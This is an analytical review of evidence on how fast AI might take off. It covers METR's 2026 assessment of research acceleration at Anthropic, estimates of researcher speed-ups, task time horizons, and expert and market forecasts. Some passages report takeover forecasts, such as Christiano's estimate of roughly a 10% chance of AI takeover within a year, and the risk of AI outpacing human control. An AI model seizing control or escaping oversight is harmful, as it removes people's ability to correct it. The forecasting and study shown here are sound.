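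Other historical cases give reason to doubt trends that seem to be heading for infinity. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion. Grace describes a similar case in which the size of British warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* appeared about a decade before then, failed commercially, and remained the largest ship by many measures for some forty years.

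These are good reasons to doubt that AI will improve without limit, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could improve very fast for a while. Thorstad could be right about every obstacle and AI could still improve in a year-long burst, which the growth models allow even when r is below 1. Such a burst would leave institutions little time to respond.

Thorstad's evidence on computing power also depends on the scale used to measure performance. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR has since produced one, the length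 of the tasks AI can complete, though longer tasks don't necessarily require proportionately more intelligence.

The initial burden of proof doesn't produce a particular probability either, because how extraordinary a takeoff seems depends on what people compare it with. It looks bizarre next to two centuries of steady economic growth, but less so next to an AI company whose models already write most of its code. Thorstad makes a good case that Chalmers and Bostrom failed to show that a singularity was likely. Showing that a fast takeoff is very unlikely would require further argument, such as good evidence that r is well below 1.

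Thorstad's discussion of policy also counts against the view that a takeoff would make economic worries moot. Like Korinek, he expects rapid growth to concentrate wealth in a few companies unless somebody intervenes. One proposed remedy is a windfall clause, which would bind a company to share its profits above a certain level. Thorstad writes that if the singularity hypothesis is true, people should devote "herculean efforts" to such clauses now. He considers them less urgent only because he doubts the hypothesis.

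### Does the black swan label fit?

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb defines a black swan as a rare event that has an extreme impact, that nothing in people's past experience convincingly pointed to, and that looks predictable afterwards because of the explanations they make up for it. The name comes from Europeans' belief that all swans were white, which they held until they came across black ones in Australia in 1697.

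Taleb illustrates the problem with a turkey. A farmer feeds it every day, and each meal makes the turkey more confident that it will be alive tomorrow, until the farmer kills it. The killing surprises the turkey but not the farmer, so whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The Innovation Show, a podcast, makes the same point about the 2008 financial crash, which shocked most people but happened much as a few had predicted.

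A takeoff would easily be extreme enough to count as a black swan, but it fits the condition about surprise badly, because people have been predicting it for more than sixty years. In 1962, Good guessed a date for it, and in 1993, Vinge named a range of years. A takeoff is closer to what Taleb calls a grey swan, a rare and extreme event that people can partly anticipate, such as a large earthquake. Its date or form could still surprise people. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he was flying two years later. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

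Dismissing a sudden takeoff as a black swan is also somewhat self-defeating. Sceptics infer from a long record of gradual progress that a sudden takeoff is improbable, and then call it a black swan. But if it really were one, past data would be a poor guide to its probability, and sceptics would lose their main evidence that the probability is low.

Stephen McAleese applies Taleb's idea to AGI and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from people who use it to justify neglect. When impacts vary enormously, one extreme case can outweigh all the others together, as one earthquake can do more damage than every smaller one combined. McAleese thinks fairness, self-driving cars and automation are important, but that AI's most extreme effect could matter more than all its other effects put together. He also warns against trusting any vivid story of how it would happen, since each added detail makes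 a prediction less likely to come true.

McAleese treats AGI as a black swan to see what would follow, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is one. Nobody has a record of past AI takeoffs from which to estimate how extreme the worst case is or how often it happens. His argument therefore gives a reason not to ignore a takeoff, but it can't establish that a takeoff should come before every other concern. Whether it should come first also depends on how people should weigh small chances of enormous losses.

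### Setting the scenario aside

Writers on automation have often judged a takeoff improbable and left it out of their analysis. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur and one of the best-known of them, is an example, though he does not use the term "black swan". In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford (2015) argues that machines are turning from tools that make workers more productive into workers themselves. He considers jobs most at risk when their tasks are predictable enough that someone else could learn them by studying a detailed record of the worker's past work. A radiologist may therefore be less safe than a plumber, despite at least thirteen years of training. Ford expected the change to hit nearly every industry at once, so workers who lost one kind of job could not simply move to another.

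None of this requires superintelligence, and Ford leaves "Super-Intelligence and the Singularity" until the ninth of ten chapters. Interviewed in *The Robots Will Take Our Jobs. Then What?* (Tian and Mahajan, 2015), he called mass unemployment a more realistic worry than Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

Ford was more explicit in an interview for Roland Berger's *The rise of artificial intelligence and the idea of singularity* (2018). He said that a singularity was possible but not inevitable, that he didn't take the idea "especially seriously", and that he spent little time worrying about it. His practical concerns were tens of millions of lost jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and attacks by hackers.

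Ford's main stated reason for scepticism was that he doubted some ideas people associate with the singularity, such as living more or less forever. This is a weak argument about probability, because AI could improve explosively without making anyone immortal. His own experience might also have made him more cautious about ruling out fast progress. In a 2009 book, he suggested that collision-avoidance systems might "over time" lead to self-driving cars, and Google introduced one within a year. He was also surprised by IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

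Ford told Roland Berger that AI might eventually help to solve all other problems, but that people would first have to deal with the inequality and unemployment it caused. Otherwise, he expected economic instability and a political backlash that could limit the technology. In that case, unemployment might affect whether a takeoff happened at all, so we could hardly assume that a takeoff would make it moot.

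Ford still focuses on the economic effects of automation, although many more people now take a takeoff seriously. In *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*, he announced an extensively updated version of the book for June 2026, covering generative AI, robotics and their effects on jobs and the economy. He can defend this focus without assuming that a takeoff is improbable, because specialised machines could put millions of people out of work before a takeoff or without one.

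## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

If AI research is starting to accelerate itself, the first signs should appear in AI companies' records. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. These figures are much more direct evidence about a takeoff than the history of bridges and steamships. But most of them come from the companies themselves, which have an incentive to show investors fast progress.

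### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

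In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR was very uncertain about it and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

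The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic understated its earlier models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The benchmarks are also getting too easy for the best models, so they measure recent gains less well than older ones.

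Even a doubled pace, which fits two years of progress into one, is far short of an intelligence explosion, which would fit several years into a few months. It matters mainly as a possible early stage of one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that people who looked only at public models could have seen an unchanged pace apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear only with scores from models that Anthropic used internally. This fits Cotra's picture of a fast takeoff that outsiders hardly notice at first.

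### Is AI the cause?

A company's models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Earlier in 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* why Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two. It might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or Anthropic might have increased its training compute unusually sharply. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggested it was about five times as large. No company can keep making jumps like that, so a larger training run would have brought future progress forward without starting a feedback loop.

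METR could check whether faster growth in training compute had caused the acceleration because it saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training. More compute makes models better, but compute growing at a constant rate can't explain why progress has sped up. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

The acceleration could also have other causes, such as better ideas from people. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would then be responsible for about 40% of all current progress (0.8 out of 2), and people and growing compute for the rest.

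METR could not publish its reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR admitted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

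METR had been much more critical of Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests showed that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one.

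In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

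The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic made a doubling one of the warning thresholds in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about immediate danger but disputed how well Anthropic had measured whether that danger was getting closer.

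### Faster researchers and faster research

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. Algorithmic progress must therefore be three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, including about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
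2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making it two to three times as fast without extra compute then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the boost must be about tenfold.

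A tenfold boost in this sense is better than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in one another's way. Cotra compares the boost to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

Her figure is close to the informal estimates Anthropic's staff give for their own work, but those estimates have varied widely, and outsiders have tended to believe smaller numbers. The table separates estimates of how much faster people work from METR's estimate of how much faster the models improve.

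| Who made the estimate | What got faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, February 2026 | Their own work, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) |
| Anthropic staff, a few months later | Their own work, with Claude Mythos | 4 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, at about the same time | The same staff's work | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Their own work, with internal models | About 12 times |
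| Cotra, November 2026 | Researchers' work, as implied by METR's result | About 10 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Overall progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In a trial by METR, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools were making them faster. The trial shows why agreement between Cotra and the staff is weak confirmation, although today's models are far better and people are less likely to mistakenly perceive a twelvefold gain than a small one.

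Cotra's result is also very sensitive to METR's. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the first step makes algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast, and the second gives a labour boost of only about threefold. Todd applied the same argument in the other direction, accepting Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 for labour and calculating that overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes METR's finding somewhat more credible, since its staff were not looking to confirm what they already believed. Several forecasters have since moved their dates for advanced AI earlier, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

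Counting code doesn't rely on self-reports, but researchers disagree about how much it shows about productivity. Anthropic has said its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold increase means people are writing code they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort. One reader described using AI to test many more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

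### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has also reported how much of its research AI does with only high-level supervision from people. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic decides what counts as research work and as high-level supervision.

The share of work that AI does isn't enough to determine how much it speeds people up. If people no longer had to spend any time on 26% of their work and the rest took as long as before, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. They might gain more, because AI also helps with tasks that they supervise closely, or less, if they have to spend time checking and correcting its output. The speed-up grows quickly as the share rises, reaching tenfold at 90% by the same calculation, so automating the remaining tasks could speed up the work more than automating all the earlier ones did.

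OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the research tasks they are given without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

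Researchers decided what to investigate and chose to delegate these tasks to agents. If they got better at spotting what an agent could do, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The rate would understate how much the agents had improved if researchers began handing over harder tasks.

### Longer tasks and lower loss

METR measures AI agents' time horizons with tests it runs itself, so the results depend less on companies' reports. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task several times. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

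A model with a time horizon of two hours doesn't reliably complete two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate can make the horizon much shorter. Todd reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%.

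METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its older tasks, so it added longer and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the best public models would reach about 170 hours, or one working month, in under ten months.

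The trend is very fast, but it doesn't show the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. The new doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 109 days. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 109 days with its previous set of tasks. The choice of tasks can therefore shift the estimate as much as a real change in pace might. The results cover public models, so they could also miss recent progress inside companies.

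Converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require data on how long researchers spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the work themselves (METR, 2026). AI agents also do worse on messy tasks without a clear test of success. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automated test.

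The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so failing at it is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to do that research by itself.

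A different measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models over several years, measured on the company's own code. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

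This is good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, because loss is a continuous measure that, unlike benchmarks, has no maximum score. It can't show what changed, because better algorithms, better data and a much larger training run all reduce loss, and METR's work on the role of compute was at a different company. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models are becoming more useful seven times as fast, since nobody knows how much a given fall in loss helps a researcher or an employer.

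Faster research might also be visible in public records of discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. The advantage is that no AI company controls this data. But a surge of mathematical proofs might only mean that models had become good at mathematics. AI companies also keep their best algorithms secret, so an intelligence explosion could begin without leaving much trace in public records.

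### Naam, Patel and the road to an explosion

Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), before METR's November findings, that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. He pointed to the short length of the tasks AI could complete, the diminishing returns to research and the rising cost of progress.

Later data have weakened the point about task length. Public models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days, and the length of task they can complete is still doubling every few months. Naam could fairly reply that research projects last for months, and that a model that succeeds at a three-day task only half the time can't be relied on to complete a whole project. That gap is large, but it will close soon if the current pace continues.

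The new evidence also shows that progress has so far accelerated despite diminishing returns. On Cotra's estimate, Anthropic's researchers had to become about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. If compute kept contributing one unit a year, doubling the pace again would require seven units from algorithms. Because the speed required rises with the square of that contribution, researchers would need to be about 49 times as fast as before AI, even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI might well provide such a boost, but the calculation gives some support to Naam's view that each step takes far more effort than the last.

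Naam's argument about cost remains largely unanswered. Benchmark scores and loss curves don't show what a company spent on them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. That may be a bargain for a researcher who now works several times as fast, and OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do. But if each further gain requires much higher spending, a slow takeoff becomes more likely.

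Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because AI only has to become very good at AI research. It could then make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting models would be better at everything else too.

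Patel's comparison with mathematics depends on AI research having quick tests too. One such test is pretraining loss. Developers could also measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel argues that improvements in one area tend to spread to others. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

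One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is choosing what to measure. A model's score on a badly chosen test can rise without the model becoming more capable in any useful way. Patel answers that developers already have good measures, and that improving training data mostly involves skills that AI researchers have. A study he helped fund compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. It also found that the data had improved mainly because researchers had learned to filter it and to generate more of it artificially.

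METR's test of evaluation design supports Wu's objection, since models that can't yet design a useful evaluation still need people to tell them what to aim for. The fall in OpenAI's loss supports Patel, since it shows very fast progress on an existing measure. Both could be right if models improve rapidly against targets that people have set, then slow down when someone has to find a better one. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker for ideas that work only at large scale, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new training method might take months and a large share of a company's chips.

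Patel's scenario also requires AI to do most of this research with little human help, which nobody has yet observed. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". People still chose the problems and judged the results. Replacing these people could suddenly speed up research if they are now the main bottleneck, but it would change much less if the main bottleneck is a shortage of chips for experiments. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, along with other material.

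## What forecasters, experts and markets expect

METR's November report on Anthropic led several forecasters to bring forward their dates for advanced AI. Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, not how fast it will improve afterwards. Someone could expect AGI next year followed by fifteen years of steady improvement, or expect AGI in 2060 and then a fast takeoff, with superintelligence a month later.

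In a widely reported forecast in late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, a lower bar than matching the best experts. His forecast is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. In its best-known results, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the 50% date was 2060.

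Any single date quoted from the AI Impacts survey partly reflects the choice of question. When the survey asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, the 50% date was 2116. When it asked when machines would beat people at every task, the date was 2047, which is 69 years earlier. The two dates should have been close, since a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job.

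AI Impacts also presented some respondents with the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority thought the argument had roughly an even chance or better of being correct. Five years is fairly slow for a sudden takeoff, though. In the first survey of the series, in 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked about the two years after human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks by the end of that period.

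For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most described the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then at parts of AI research, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

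Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so their sample probably takes the idea more seriously than the field as a whole does. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, refers to "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It gives no probability, and it has a similar sampling problem because people who thought the risk negligible had little reason to sign.

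Many surveys don't cover takeoff speed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 42% agreed. The result doesn't show how many would still have agreed if they had expected AGI to become superintelligence within weeks.

### Economists and rapid progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Respondents had to choose between three scenarios for 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate one, it can run research laboratories semi-autonomously; and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks.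 In the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, which leaves 39% for the slow one.

The 14% is not the chance of a takeoff, because the rapid scenario specifies only how capable AI will be in 2030. AI could reach that level gradually, or reach it and then stall.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports economists' predictions for 2050 under a scenario of rapid AI progress. The US economy would be growing by 3.5% a year, compared with 2.4% in 2025. About 55% of adults would be in the labour force, equivalent to roughly 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth would hold 80% of the wealth, the highest share since 1939. At 3.5% a year, output doubles every 20 years, whereas even Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes a doubling in four years.

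Economists who assume that AI will outperform people at many things still expect a recognisable economy twenty years later, with serious problems of employment and inequality. They also think policy would still work, and estimate that job retraining would add about 2.76 million people to the labour force in the rapid scenario. An AI researcher might reply that the economists have not taken the scenario seriously enough, and that machines able to do most physical work would raise growth far above 3.5%. The growth models with full automation support that reply, but the economists may be assuming that people will keep doing many tasks.

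The institute also asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The institute has since corrected its wording.

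METR (2025) addressed speed more directly in a pilot survey run with the institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if models achieved various hypothetical results in tests of research ability. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but the design is good because it separates beliefs about when AI will be able to do research from beliefs about what would happen next.

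### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group revised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved its authors' dates only slightly earlier.

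The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If both forecasts are right, the two milestones could be only months apart.

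METR's findings were the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, and three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November at under 4%. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
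- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all rely on data from one company over a short period. Several also depend on METR's central estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller figure. The group could not settle on why its earlier model had gone wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the corrected version.

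Christiano's warning attracted more attention, partly because he had long been the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff and had recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He said the chance of AI taking over in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that they "should stop that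 right now".

Other forecasters found such dates too early. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less than 50% likely, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either would justify serious planning.

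| Who | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | November 2027 | About 33% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
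| Erdil | Explosion to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Economists | The rapid-progress scenario | 2030 | 14% |

Erdil is sceptical about the typical case, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he still sees a 20% chance of something extreme within about two years. That figure combines his estimates of how likely AI is to automate research in time and how likely an explosion is if it does. Someone who gave 40% to automation by then and 50% to an explosion afterwards would reach the same total as someone who gave 20% to automation and considered an explosion certain to follow. A forecaster who gives a low probability before 2029 may therefore doubt only that automation will come that soon, and still expect a fast takeoff once it does.

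### Track records

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well.

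Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. In another survey, the median expert expected a score of 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that a model scored 33% on a recent set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

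Bolder forecasters have had mixed results. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters with a median date of 2030 for human-level AI was about right on benchmarks for 2025 but underestimated revenue.

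A good record of forecasting benchmarks is not enough reason to trust someone's forecast of a takeoff. Good benchmark forecasts mostly require spotting a trend and extending it, and Todd's main mistake was doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last. A takeoff depends on whether progress feeds back on itself strongly enough to change the trend, and forecasters can be right about the trend for years without any insight into that.

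The growth models show that a forecaster's early accuracy would reveal little about the accuracy of their longer-term predictions. Suppose one forecaster believes that r, the returns to research effort, is 1.5 and another believes it is 0.8. If AI software first doubles in efficiency in six months, the first forecaster expects the next doubling to take 4.8 months and the second expects 7.1. Their predicted dates for the second doubling are only about ten weeks apart, a difference that noise in benchmark data could easily hide. Yet the first forecaster expects the first ten doublings to take 26 months in total, while the second expects them to take more than twelve years.

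Revenue is an even less direct guide. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. They may have done so by selling existing models to more customers, without AI improving itself. In the fast takeoff that Cotra describes, a company could keep its best models for its own research and earn nothing from them. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

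Forecasters who misjudged AI capabilities still predicted the economic effects well. Todd reports that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. People who cite his results as proof that sceptics underestimate everything about AI leave out these economic forecasts.

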